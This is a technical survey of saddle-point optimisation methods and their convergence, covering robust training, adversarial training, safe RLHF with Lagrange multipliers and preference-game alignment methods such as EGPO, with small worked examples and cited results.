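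For w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0), y = 1 and a limit of 0.1 on each coordinate, the worst perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1), which lowers the margin from 2 to 2 − 0.1·3 = 1.7. The expression inside h is concave in w, and h is convex and non-increasing, so the worst-case loss is convex in w. Training is then an ordinary minimisation problem with no inner maximisation.

The norm ‖w‖* has kinks, which limit plain gradient methods to an error of order 1/√k after k steps. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) replaces δ·‖w‖* with a new variable constrained to be at least δ·‖w‖*. The objective is then smooth, and projected gradient descent has an error of order 1/k, or 1/k² with acceleration. For regression, the paper uses a different reformulation. On a genetic data set of 504 wheat lines, its regression solver finished in under five minutes,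 while a general-purpose convex solver had not finished after a day.

Penalising the perturbation d is another way to get concavity. The opponent maximises loss − ρ·|d|² over all d, and a large enough ρ outweighs the curvature of the loss in d. For the logistic loss and a linear classifier with weights w, this curvature is at most |w|²/4, so ρ > |w|²/8 is enough. If the weights stay in a bounded set, a single ρ makes the whole problem convex-concave, and strongly concave in the perturbations.

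### Two groups with opposite goals

Let the model be a single number θ, and let two groups have the losses (θ − 1)²/2 and (θ + 1)²/2. If q is the weight of the first group, the objective is

f(θ, q) = q·(θ − 1)²/2 + (1 − q)·(θ + 1)²/2 = θ²/2 + 1/2 − 2θ·(q − 1/2).

The saddle point is θ = 0 and q = 1/2. With p = q − 1/2, a GDA step is

θ_{t+1} = (1 − eta)·θ_t + 2·eta·p_t, p_{t+1} = p_t − 2·eta·θ_t.

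The matrix of this step has determinant 1 − eta + 4·eta² and trace 2 − eta. Its two eigenvalues are complex for every eta > 0, so each has a squared length equal to the determinant. Near the saddle, where q does not touch 0 or 1, GDA therefore multiplies the squared error in the long run by

1 − eta + 4·eta²

per step. This is below 1 exactly when eta is below 1/4. The best step size is 1/8, where the factor is 0.9375 and a thousandfold cut in distance takes about 214 steps.

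The objective has curvature only in θ, and the coupling transfers it to q, as in the earlier results on one-sided curvature. At eta = 1/4, GDA circles the saddle without getting closer, while EG multiplies the squared distance by 0.5625 per step. EG needs about 24 steps, or 48 gradients, to reduce the distance by a factor of 1,000.

If the losses are instead θ and −θ, the objective becomes 2θp, which is xy with a stronger coupling. GDA therefore spirals outwards until q reaches 0 or 1, as it does in matching pennies. Nearly linear losses are common in practice. For example, the logistic loss is almost linear on badly misclassified examples.

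Weight decay, which adds (mu/2)·θ², and a penalty ν·KL(q, uniform), which keeps the group weights close to equal, supply the missing curvature. For two groups, the second derivative of the KL divergence in q is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is at least 4, so the penalty has curvature of at least 4ν. With mu = 0.1 and ν = 0.025, the curvature at the saddle is 0.1 in both variables, and a GDA step multiplies the squared distance to the saddle by about 1 − 0.2·eta + 4.01·eta². At the best step size, about 0.025, GDA needs about 5,500 steps to reduce the distance by a factor of 1,000, while EG with eta = 1/4 needs about 49.

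The penalty changes the problem, but by a controlled amount. Maximising over q exactly gives the objective

ν·ln((e^(R_1(w)/ν) + ... + e^(R_m(w)/ν))/m),

which lies between the largest group loss and the largest group loss minus ν·ln m. With two groups and ν = 0.025, the difference is at most 0.017. Many users want the penalty anyway, because it stops the opponent from putting all the weight on a few outliers.

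### DRAGO and its linear rate

With many examples, computing every loss at every step takes too long. Estimating the worst-case weights from a small batch gives a biased gradient, because the weights depend on all the losses together. This bias does not vanish, so the method converges to the wrong point.

Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui (2024), in *DRAGO*, solve the penalised problem

min over w, max over q, of q_1·ℓ_1(w) + ... + q_n·ℓ_n(w) − ν·D(q, uniform) + (mu/2)·|w|²,

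where ℓ_i is the loss on example i and D is a strongly convex divergence such as KL. DRAGO stores past losses, gradients and weights. In each iteration it refreshes one block of these in a fixed rotation and uses random batches to correct the stored estimates. An extra term in the step for w keeps it close to its recent values, so the stored information does not go out of date too quickly. Because the corrections shrink as the iterates settle, the noise shrinks with them, and there is no noise floor at a constant step size.

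The theorem assumes that each ℓ_i is convex, with slope at most G and a gradient whose Lipschitz constant is L. The number of iterations for accuracy ε is then of order

(n/b + K·L/mu + (n/b)·√(n·G²/(mu·ν)))·log(1/ε),

where b is the batch size and K is n times the largest weight that the allowed set gives any example. If no weight may exceed 2/n, then K = 2. The expected squared distance of the final pair (w_T, q_T) from the saddle point falls geometrically, so this is a linear rate for the last iterate. The rate holds for every positive ν, whereas earlier methods with linear rates required ν to be large. A small ν still makes the problem harder, since dividing it by 1,000 multiplies the last term by about 32.

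Mehta and colleagues tested DRAGO on linear regression with six data sets and on text classification, limiting the largest weight in both. On a robot-arm data set with 6,553 examples, DRAGO reduced the relative error of the worst-case loss to 10⁻⁷ within a second, while the variance-reduced baseline LSVRG only reached 10⁻². For text classification, they fine-tuned the language model BERT on other examples, froze it, and trained a linear classifier with 270 parameters on its outputs, so the problem DRAGO solved was convex. Within four seconds DRAGO came close to an error of 10⁻⁵, while the errors of the two baselines were 100 to 1,000 times larger.

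Optimistic steps reach a linear rate on the same kind of problem without stored gradients. In *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025) combine OGDA for the model with OMWU for the weights and use the same penalty weight tau for both players. For convex losses, they prove that |w_t − w*|² + KL(q*, q_t) shrinks by a factor of about 1 − gamma·tau/2 per step, where gamma is the step size. Every step uses all n examples, but the number of steps does not grow with n, whereas DRAGO's bound contains √n. This is because the OMWU analysis uses the largest change in any ℓ_i, which is at most G·|w − w'|, while the Euclidean norm of the vector of changes can be √n times larger.

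### Why a network's weights cannot simply be averaged

When the features come from a network that is still training, the group losses are no longer convex, so the proofs no longer guarantee convergence, even at a slower rate. The classical guarantee for GDA's averaged iterate relies on Jensen's inequality, which can fail without convexity.

Averaging weights can increase the loss even in a network with two weights. Let the output be a·w·x and the target at x = 1 be 1, so the loss is (a·w − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have loss 0, but their average, (0, 0), has loss 1. Larger networks have the same problem on a much greater scale, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function.

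Two kinds of averaging remain valid when the loss isn't convex in the weights. One is to store all T networks and pick one at random for each use, so the expected loss equals the average of the networks' losses without Jensen's inequality. The other is to average the networks' outputs, which works for most losses because they are convex in the output. Both require storing every network, and averaging outputs also requires running them all. Neither restores the full guarantee, because the proof also requires the model player to have low regret, which gradient descent ensures only for convex losses.

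*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) studies group robustness with both opponents, one that reweights groups and another that perturbs the features within each group. It proves a 1/√T rate for the average iterate, but only with a fixed feature map, so that the problem is convex in the remaining parameters. The paper presents this as an idealised case, not a description of the joint training of all layers.

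Group weights are also used to train language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts mathematical problems into groups by how often the model has recently solved them. An opponent raises the weight of groups with high loss, using multiplicative weights on a running average of the losses. The weights scale each problem's contribution to the update of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores an answer relative to other answers to the same problem.

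DRAGO's theorem covers the final iterate, whereas the guarantee of Panaganti and colleagues is the classical regret bound for averaged iterates. Their bound requires convex losses and fixed groups, but their language models have non-convex losses and the groups change as the model improves. They treat the bound as a guiding principle for actual training.

Their measured gains are nevertheless substantial. They count the share of problems for which at least one of eight answers is correct:

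| Model (Qwen3 base) | GRPO | GRPO with group weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7% | 55.7% |
| 4 billion parameters | 56.3% | 63.7% |
| 8 billion parameters | 62.0% | 67.6% |

These figures come from the peak checkpoint of each run, while the theorem concerns the average iterate. They do not show whether the last iterate converges or keeps moving between groups.

### What weight averaging does in practice

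People do average network weights, with success, but they average points that lie close together. The usual tool is an exponential moving average (EMA), which updates the averaged weights w̄ after every step:

w̄ ← tau·w̄ + (1 − tau)·w.

With tau = 0.9995, the average covers roughly the last 2,000 steps. In the two-weight network, averaging the nearby points (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) gives (1, 1), which is better than either. Near a solution, the loss often behaves like a convex function along the directions in which the weights fluctuate, but no general theorem guarantees this.

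Such an average also damps rotation. Alternating GDA on xy with step size 0.1 turns by about 0.1 radians per step. Once the starting point has negligible weight in an EMA with tau = 0.9995, the averaged point stays within about 0.5% of the circle's radius from the saddle. On real networks, the better-documented benefit is less noise. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, found that training with an EMA needs less learning-rate decay and that the averaged solutions differ from the last iterates, so averaging does more than remove noise from the final point.

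In adversarial training, the last iterate can be much less robust than an average of the iterates. Fast adversarial training replaces a multi-step attack with a single step, which saves much computation but can fail suddenly. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, used it to train an 18-layer network on the image data set CIFAR-10, saving the current weights and their exponential moving average (EMA) every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, the current weights' accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while their accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The EMA's accuracy under attack stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

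Pan then evaluated points on the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. For checkpoints after the collapse, the training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the line, but robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. The single-step opponent had stopped finding damaging perturbations, so the training loss no longer measured the worst case. Unlike the rotation of GDA on xy, this failure comes from an opponent too weak to supply a useful gradient.

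Pan's remedy resets the weights to their EMA when robust accuracy on validation data drops by more than a threshold. This resembles re-centring a regulariser, except that it happens only after such a drop. Combined with a training method designed for it, the reset prevented every collapse, whereas half of the CIFAR-10 runs without the reset collapsed. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, averaged 50.45% over four runs. Constantly pulling the weights towards their EMA with moderate strength destroyed training, because it also held back useful progress.

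The averaged weights can collapse too. In four of 11 collapsed runs from an existing CIFAR-10 benchmark, the EMA also collapsed, 6 to 24 epochs later. Resetting also fails for the simplest single-step training, where the weights drift steadily in one direction and the average follows. Networks with batch normalisation store statistics of their activations, and Pan saw the benefit of averaging only after recomputing these for the averaged weights.

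Training with multi-step attacks avoids the sudden collapse but has a slower problem called robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test data falls late in training while robustness on the training data keeps improving. *MEAT* (2024) reports that averaging the weights raises the best robust accuracy of a run, but that this accuracy then declines as fast as it does without averaging. Practitioners therefore often stop early and keep the best checkpoint. Last-iterate convergence would not remove this problem, because the final iterate could solve the training problem better and still do worse on new data.

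### Look-ahead steps against restarted attacks

The standard method for training robust networks comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which casts the task as a nonconvex-nonconcave saddle-point problem. For each batch, the method takes several projected gradient steps on the inputs to strengthen the attack, then one training step on the perturbed batch. The paper reports a steady fall in the training loss under this attack. Finding the worst perturbation is generally intractable for a network, so a stronger attack can reveal lower robustness. On CIFAR-10, one network kept 50.0% accuracy against 7 attack steps and 45.8% against 20.

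The attacker starts afresh each time an example comes up, so no y_t carries over from step to step and lags behind the model. This removes most of the rotation that EG and OGDA were designed to control. With a perfect attacker, training is gradient descent on the worst-case loss.

That loss can have kinks, which cause a different problem. In the two-group example, suppose the opponent always plays its exact best response. The model then minimises (|θ| + 1)²/2, which has a corner at 0. Gradient descent with eta = 0.1 eventually jumps between about −0.053 and 0.053, and EG jumps between about 0.06 and 0.16. Smaller steps help, as does a penalty on the opponent, which rounds off the corner.

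Look-ahead steps can help more when the opponent's state persists, as group weights do. The closest recent test is by Feoktistov and colleagues, whose practical method, ALSO, replaces the model's optimistic gradient step with an optimistic Adam step. In one experiment they trained a small network on handwritten digits against several attacks, including a single-step gradient attack and image transformations, with one weight per attack. ALSO had higher average accuracy across the attacks than the other DRO methods tested, and than AdamW, a standard optimiser, with uniformly sampled attacks.

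Feoktistov and colleagues also trained networks on 14 tabular data sets with one weight per example. ALSO had the best mean result on 11 of them, though often by small margins. DRAGO, despite its linear rate on convex problems, did worse than AdamW on 13 of the 14. ALSO's theorem for networks guarantees only that it finds a point where the worst-case loss has a small gradient. The comparisons with other methods change the reweighting, the optimiser and the look-ahead together, so they do not isolate the effect of the look-ahead. Their separate ablation supports keeping it.

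There is little other evidence. Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, add what they call an extragradient step to adversarial training and report better robustness on image data. Their trial step moves the weights to make the model less certain about the adversarial examples, and the model then trains on examples generated with those weights. EG uses the same objective for its trial step and its actual step, so these results do not test EG.

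Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Updates for the Win*, train networks against perturbed inputs with the quadratic penalty described above. Their method, AdaSGDA, takes simultaneous gradient steps with orthogonalised update matrices and step sizes that adapt to past gradients. On four image data sets, it outperformed tuned baselines including stochastic GDA, two adaptive variants and AdamW, but the baselines did not include EG or an optimistic method. The theorem bounds the average, over all steps, of the gradient norm of the worst-case loss at order T^(−1/4), so it gives no guarantee for the final network.

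## Language models trained under constraints or by self-play

Two ways of training language models seek a saddle point, and in both, people normally use the model from the last iterate. In the first, a multiplier increases the penalty on unsafe answers while the model is trained to be helpful. In the second, the model is trained to give answers that human judges prefer to those of a copy of itself.

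### Helpfulness with a price on harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's comparisons of answers and then trains the language model, or policy, to earn a high reward. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Safe RLHF adds a second reward for harmlessness and requires its average to reach a threshold. With one constraint, the Lagrangian is

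L(π, λ) = E[R(y) + λ·C(y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref),

where y is a response drawn from the policy π, R is its helpfulness, and C is its safety reward minus the threshold. The policy maximises L, and the multiplier λ ≥ 0 minimises it, so λ rises whenever the average of C is negative. If π can be any probability distribution over responses, L is strongly concave in π and linear in λ.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give an example with two responses. The first has helpfulness 1 and the second has 0, and the constraint allows the first response at most 30% of the time. If p is its probability, then

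L = p + λ(0.3 − p) − β·KL(p, 0.3), with β = 0.05.

The saddle point is p = 0.3 and λ = 1. For a fixed λ, the best policy adds (1 − λ)/β to the reference model's log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)). The best p is 0.76 when λ = 0.9 and 0.055 when λ = 1.1, so a 10% error in the multiplier produces a very different model. Without the penalty, L equals 0.3 for every p when λ = 1, so even the exact multiplier would not determine the policy.

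### Oscillation in constrained decision processes

Most of the evidence that the last policy can be unsafe comes from constrained Markov decision processes (constrained MDPs). In these problems, an agent acts over many steps, its actions influence the state it faces next, and it maximises one expected total reward while keeping another above a threshold. The standard problem has no KL penalty, and its Lagrangian is bilinear, as in the xy example, when a policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state.

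Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, compared four methods on such a problem, all with step size 0.1. The usual method, NPG-PD, updates the policy with a natural policy gradient step (a multiplicative weights update when the policy is a table of probabilities) and the multiplier with a gradient step. It oscillated, and its last policy violated the constraint. Adding an entropy term for the policy and a quadratic term for the multiplier damped the oscillation but gave a slightly lower reward. An optimistic method hardly oscillated and reached the highest reward. The fourth method, which adjusts the multiplier with a rule from control engineering, did not oscillate, but its reward was far from optimal.

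An average can hide such violations. Suppose p alternates between 0.1 and 0.5 in the two-response example. The average is 0.3, so the constraint holds exactly on average, but every second policy gives the risky response half the time. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call this error cancellation and found it in simulations. They generated a random problem with five states and five actions in which the reward conflicts with the constraint, because otherwise a policy can satisfy the constraint easily and nothing oscillates. The unregularised method kept violating the constraint. A larger learning rate made the oscillations faster but not smaller, and only regularisation reduced them.

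Most of the proven rates for the last policy are slow. The table gives the order of the number of policy steps needed to bring both the loss of reward and the constraint violation down to ε, ignoring logarithms. The last column sets the hidden constants to 1.

| Method | Source | Constraints | Order of steps | Value at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised | Ding and colleagues | One | 1/ε⁶ | 1,000,000 |
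| Regularised | Müller and colleagues | Several | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10,000,000,000 |
| Regularised, one policy step per multiplier step | Lu and colleagues | Several | 1/ε^3.5 | 3,200 |
| Regularised, two policy steps per multiplier step | Lu and colleagues | Several | 1/ε^2.75 | 560 |

The last two rows come from *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). With K policy steps per multiplier step, the exponent is 2 + 3/2^K. A small multiplier step barely changes the policy's target, so a policy that starts close to the target can follow it with a few steps each time. To get the policy to deploy, their method solves the regularised problem once more for the final multiplier. On a constrained problem with one state and two actions, the method converged while NPG-PD oscillated.

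Ding and colleagues also proved a linear rate for their optimistic method. The proof assumes that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, and that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often. According to Lu and colleagues, the rate depends on constants that can be unbounded.

### Whether the KL penalty already stops the oscillation

Li and colleagues motivate their optimistic method with a bilinear problem on which simultaneous gradient steps spiral outwards. They conclude that the usual methods may fail in RLHF too, because the Lagrangian L is linear in λ. But the KL penalty in RLHF adds curvature in the policy, and curvature in one variable can be enough for a linear rate if the coupling passes it on to the other.

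Their two-response example is small enough to check this. Let u be the log-odds of p, α the policy's step size and s the multiplier's. The simultaneous method is

u_{t+1} = u_t + α(1 − λ_t − β(u_t − u_ref)), λ_{t+1} = max(0, λ_t + s(p_t − 0.3)).

Near the saddle, p − 0.3 is about 0.21 times u − u_ref, because the derivative of p with respect to u is p(1 − p). The step then becomes a two-by-two matrix with determinant

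1 − α(β − 0.21·s).

As in the two-group example, each step multiplies the squared distance to the saddle by this determinant in the long run, except when s is very small. The method converges locally if 0.21·s is below β, which means s below about 0.24. Li and colleagues used α = s = 0.6, which gives a determinant of 1.046, so the iterates spiral outwards, as in the paper's plot. With β = 0, no positive s satisfies the condition, which agrees with the oscillations in constrained MDPs.

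The next table compares several updates near the saddle, all with α = 0.6 and β = 0.05.

| Update | Multiplier step s | Factor for the squared distance | Steps to cut the distance 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 0.6 | 1.046 | Diverges |
| Simultaneous | 0.1 | 0.983 | 790 |
| Multiplier responds to the new policy | 0.6 | 0.970 | 450 |
| Simultaneous, look-ahead for the multiplier only | 0.6 | 0.974 | 530 |
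| Li and colleagues' optimistic method | 0.6 | 0.887 | 120 |

Updating the multiplier after the policy is enough to stop the divergence in this example. Li and colleagues' general template for existing safe-RLHF methods already uses this order. Their bilinear counterexample uses a less stable method than the template because it updates both at once.

The usual method therefore need not diverge, but its stability under simultaneous updates depends on the size of the penalty. With one active constraint and a separate probability for every response, 0.21 generalises to the variance of C under the policy, averaged over prompts. If that variance were 4, the multiplier step would have to stay below 0.0125 at β = 0.05. Look-ahead updates are still useful in practice because they allow larger steps and converge faster, though the case for them is weaker than the bilinear example suggests.

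Other methods avoid the rotation by solving for the policy. For a fixed λ, the best distribution over responses is proportional to

π_ref(y)·exp((R(y) + λ·C(y))/β).

Substituting the ideal distribution leaves a smooth convex problem in λ alone. One-shot methods solve this problem first, then train the language model only once, for the resulting λ. However, the network may not be able to represent the ideal distribution. Multi-shot methods retrain the network almost to convergence for every new λ, which takes much more computation.

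### What the optimistic method guarantees

Li and colleagues' method, which they call OPD, applies Popov's scheme to both the policy and the multiplier, with KL divergence in place of squared distance for the policy. The theorem states that

KL(π*, π_t) + |λ* − λ_t|² ≤ constant·ρ^t, for some ρ < 1.

This is a linear rate for the last iterate, and it holds for several constraints at once. The proof makes three assumptions:

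- Some policy satisfies all constraints with room to spare.
- All rewards are bounded.
- The reference policy gives every response a positive probability.

The step sizes depend only on the number of constraints and the largest reward, so they do not have to shrink with β.

The theorem covers policies that can be any distribution over responses. For a policy with parameters, such as a network, Li and colleagues replace the exact updates with natural gradient steps and assume that each step lands within a fixed error of the ideal one. This adds a term to the bound, equal to the effect of the error multiplied by up to 2/(1 − ρ), or 200 when ρ = 0.99. A useful guarantee therefore needs very accurate steps, and the experiments do not measure their accuracy.

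In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public data set of preferences about helpfulness and safety. They updated the policy with the clipped gradient steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and used look-ahead steps (OGDA) only for the multiplier. They chose large step sizes, including 0.5 for the logarithm of the multiplier, to make the standard method unstable. The optimistic version satisfied the constraint with competitive rewards, while the standard version ended less safe. On test prompts, the optimistic version scored higher on both helpfulness and safety.

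This supports the claim that look-ahead steps tolerate larger step sizes. It does not show an advantage over a standard method with a well-chosen multiplier step, which the two-response example suggests would also be stable. The test scores came from the same reward and safety models used in training, so the scores could miss any harm the safety model fails to detect.

### A game between two policies

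The reward model in RLHF usually follows the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a score and the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other. Such scores cannot represent cyclic preferences. Suppose one third of judges rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

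Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equally many comparisons of each pair gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged. If that policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a model that always writes C beats it 62% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

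Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023 to look for a policy that no other policy beats, an approach they called Nash learning from human feedback. Let P(π ≻ π') be the probability that a judge prefers a response from π to one from π'. The game is

max over π, min over π', of P(π ≻ π').

This matrix game has value 1/2 because a policy ties with a copy of itself, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. In the example, the equilibrium policy produces each response one third of the time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the equilibrium must be a mixture whenever no response has a majority against all others.

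The regularised game gives each player a KL penalty,

P(π ≻ π') − β·KL(π, π_ref) + β·KL(π', π_ref),

and both players have the same equilibrium policy,

π*(y) proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π*)/β).

This is a quantal response equilibrium with the reference model in place of the uniform distribution. With β = 0.1, the probabilities in the example are about 0.63, 0.07 and 0.30, and C still beats this policy 59% of the time. With β = 0.01, they are about 0.34, 0.29 and 0.37, and no response beats the policy more than 51% of the time.

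### EGPO's rate and its noise term

Since the game is symmetric, one policy can play both sides. Zhou and colleagues give every response y its own parameter θ_y, with π(y) proportional to exp(θ_y). Let w(π) be the vector of win rates of all responses against π. Extragradient preference optimisation (EGPO) is then

trial point: θ' = (1 − eta·β)·θ_t + eta·β·θ_ref + eta·w(π_t)
actual step: θ_{t+1} = (1 − eta·β)·θ_t + eta·β·θ_ref + eta·w(π'),

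where π' is the policy with parameters θ'. If the estimated win rates contain independent noise whose variance is at most about σ², then

E[KL(π*, π_T)] ≤ (1 − eta·β)^T·KL(π*, π_0) + 4σ²·ln(3n)/β,

where n is the number of responses and eta is at most 1/(β + 2n + 1).

With the largest allowed step in the three-response game, the first term falls by a factor of 1,000 in about 490 steps at β = 0.1 and 4,800 at β = 0.01. With 100 responses and β = 0.1, this takes about 13,900 steps. The dependence on n comes from the limit on the step size. In Cen and colleagues' earlier analysis of regularised OMWU, the step-size limit depends only on the payoffs, so a different proof might remove the dependence on n.

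The noise term can be large. A single vote has variance up to 1/4. With three responses and β = 0.1, reducing the term to 0.01 takes about 2,200 votes on every response for every gradient. For comparison, the KL divergence from the reference policy to the equilibrium is only about 0.15 at the start. Smaller steps do not reduce the noise term in this bound. For GDA on strongly monotone problems, however, the noise floor shrinks with the step size, so the bound is probably pessimistic.

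For the original game, Zhou and colleagues start from a uniform reference policy and set β = ε/(4·ln n). EGPO then reaches a duality gap of ε after order 1/(eta·ε) steps, ignoring logarithms. Their comparison with other methods for this game, in simplified form, is:

| Method | Guarantee for the regularised game | Last iterate | Steps to a gap of ε in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online mirror descent | 1/T | No | 1/ε² |
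| Nash-MD | (1 − eta·β)^T, plus a floor of order eta/β | Yes | No bound |
| SPO, SPPO | None | No | 1/ε² |
| INPO | 1/T, if the policy stays near the reference | Yes | No bound |
| MPO | 1/(1 + eta·β)^T | Yes | Converges, no bound |
| ONPO | None | No | 1/ε |
| EGPO | (1 − eta·β)^T | Yes | 1/ε |

EGPO also needs only one gradient step for each update, whereas methods such as SPPO, MPO and ONPO define each new policy as the minimiser of an inner loss, which a network can only approximate with a few gradient steps. EGPO's loss is the squared error between the log-probability ratio of two responses (relative to the reference model) and the difference in their win rates divided by β.

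### EGPO on a language model

Zhou and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. A second model of the same size, trained on public preference data, served as the judge. They ran each method for 10 epochs and kept its two checkpoints with the highest win rates against the reference model. The table lists the range over these two checkpoints or, in the right column, over all their pairings with EGPO's two checkpoints.

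| Method | Win rate against the reference | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 76.9–77.4% | – |
| Nash-MD | 72.8–72.9% | 53.3–56.0% |
| Online mirror descent | 71.8–72.8% | 56.4–57.9% |
| MPO | 70.2–71.9% | 50.6–53.1% |
| Nash-MD, policy-gradient version | 55.1–55.2% | 73.6–74.2% |

EGPO was best in every comparison, but its advantage over MPO was small. The two EGPO checkpoints came from epochs 5 and 8, so the table compares good checkpoints and does not test the last iterate.

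Zhou and colleagues also see evidence of non-transitive preferences in these results, because MPO did worse than Nash-MD against the reference but beat it directly. This pattern can also arise when each response has a single score. Suppose the reference always scores 0, one model always scores 1, and another scores 3 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Under Bradley-Terry, the steady model beats the reference 73% of the time and the variable one only 68%, yet the variable model beats the steady one 58% of the time. We therefore cannot tell from win rates between models whether the judge's preferences between individual responses are non-transitive.

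In the small simulations, where the policy is a table of probabilities and the win rates are exact, EGPO's error formed a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Its lead was largest at β = 0.01, and plain online mirror descent did about as well at larger β, so the trial step seems to matter mainly when the penalty is weak. This matches the two-response example for safe RLHF, where a strong enough penalty makes the plain method stable.

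### Follow-ups on bias and exploration

EGPO's guarantee for the original game relies on a small β. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) drops the regulariser and analyses OMWU. It proves that if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability, OMWU's last iterate converges linearly to an equilibrium after an initial phase, even when the equilibrium is not unique.

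This is consistent with OMWU being slow on some games, because the constants depend on the smallest probability in the limiting equilibrium. In the bound, halving this probability multiplies the steps per digit of accuracy by 8 and the length of the initial phase by up to 64, other things equal. In simulations with 10 and 100 responses, OMWU kept improving after the regularised methods had stopped at the error caused by their bias. Chen and colleagues did not have the resources to test it on a language model.

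The assumption is also hard to satisfy for language. If an equilibrium gives every response positive probability, then every response ties against it, including nonsense. Some texts will surely lose to it, so the theorem can apply only to a restricted set of responses that are all competitive.

In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the case where the algorithm must learn the preferences from its own samples. They showed that the loss of the standard iterative approach during learning can grow exponentially with 1/β. The formula for the regularised equilibrium suggests why. It allows the ratio of two responses' probabilities to differ from the reference model's ratio by a factor of up to e^(1/β), which is about 500 million at β = 0.05. A policy can thus almost stop producing a response before there are enough comparisons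 to judge its value. Their method removes the exponential dependence by adding a term like that of supervised fine-tuning and a second policy that explores.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same KL-regularised game to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

### From tables of probabilities to networks

The linear rates for OPD, EGPO and OMWU assume a separate parameter for every response to every prompt, or some other way to represent any distribution over responses. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a step that improves the answer to one prompt also changes the answers to others. The objective is then no longer concave in the parameters being updated, and neither Popov's argument nor the contraction for regularised games applies directly.

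The theory does cover one intermediate case, policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, up to a normalising constant. Lu and colleagues keep the order 1/ε^3.5 for these policies if the approximation error is at most of order ε⁴, whereas Ding and colleagues' result for their regularised method requires order ε⁸. For ε = 0.1, with constants set to 1, the permitted errors are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸. Nobody has established that a language model meets such a condition.

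The number of possible responses, n, is also a problem for the preference game. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, ln n is about 1,080, so EGPO's theorem would require β of about 0.00001 for a gap of 0.05 in the original game. The step size, limited to about 1/(2n), would be so small that the algorithm would barely move.

EGPO's training loss also requires pairs of responses sampled uniformly from all possible responses, almost all of which are gibberish. Zhou and colleagues instead sampled from the current model at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and restricted each choice to the ten most likely tokens. The trained networks therefore would not follow the update in the theorem even without sampling noise.
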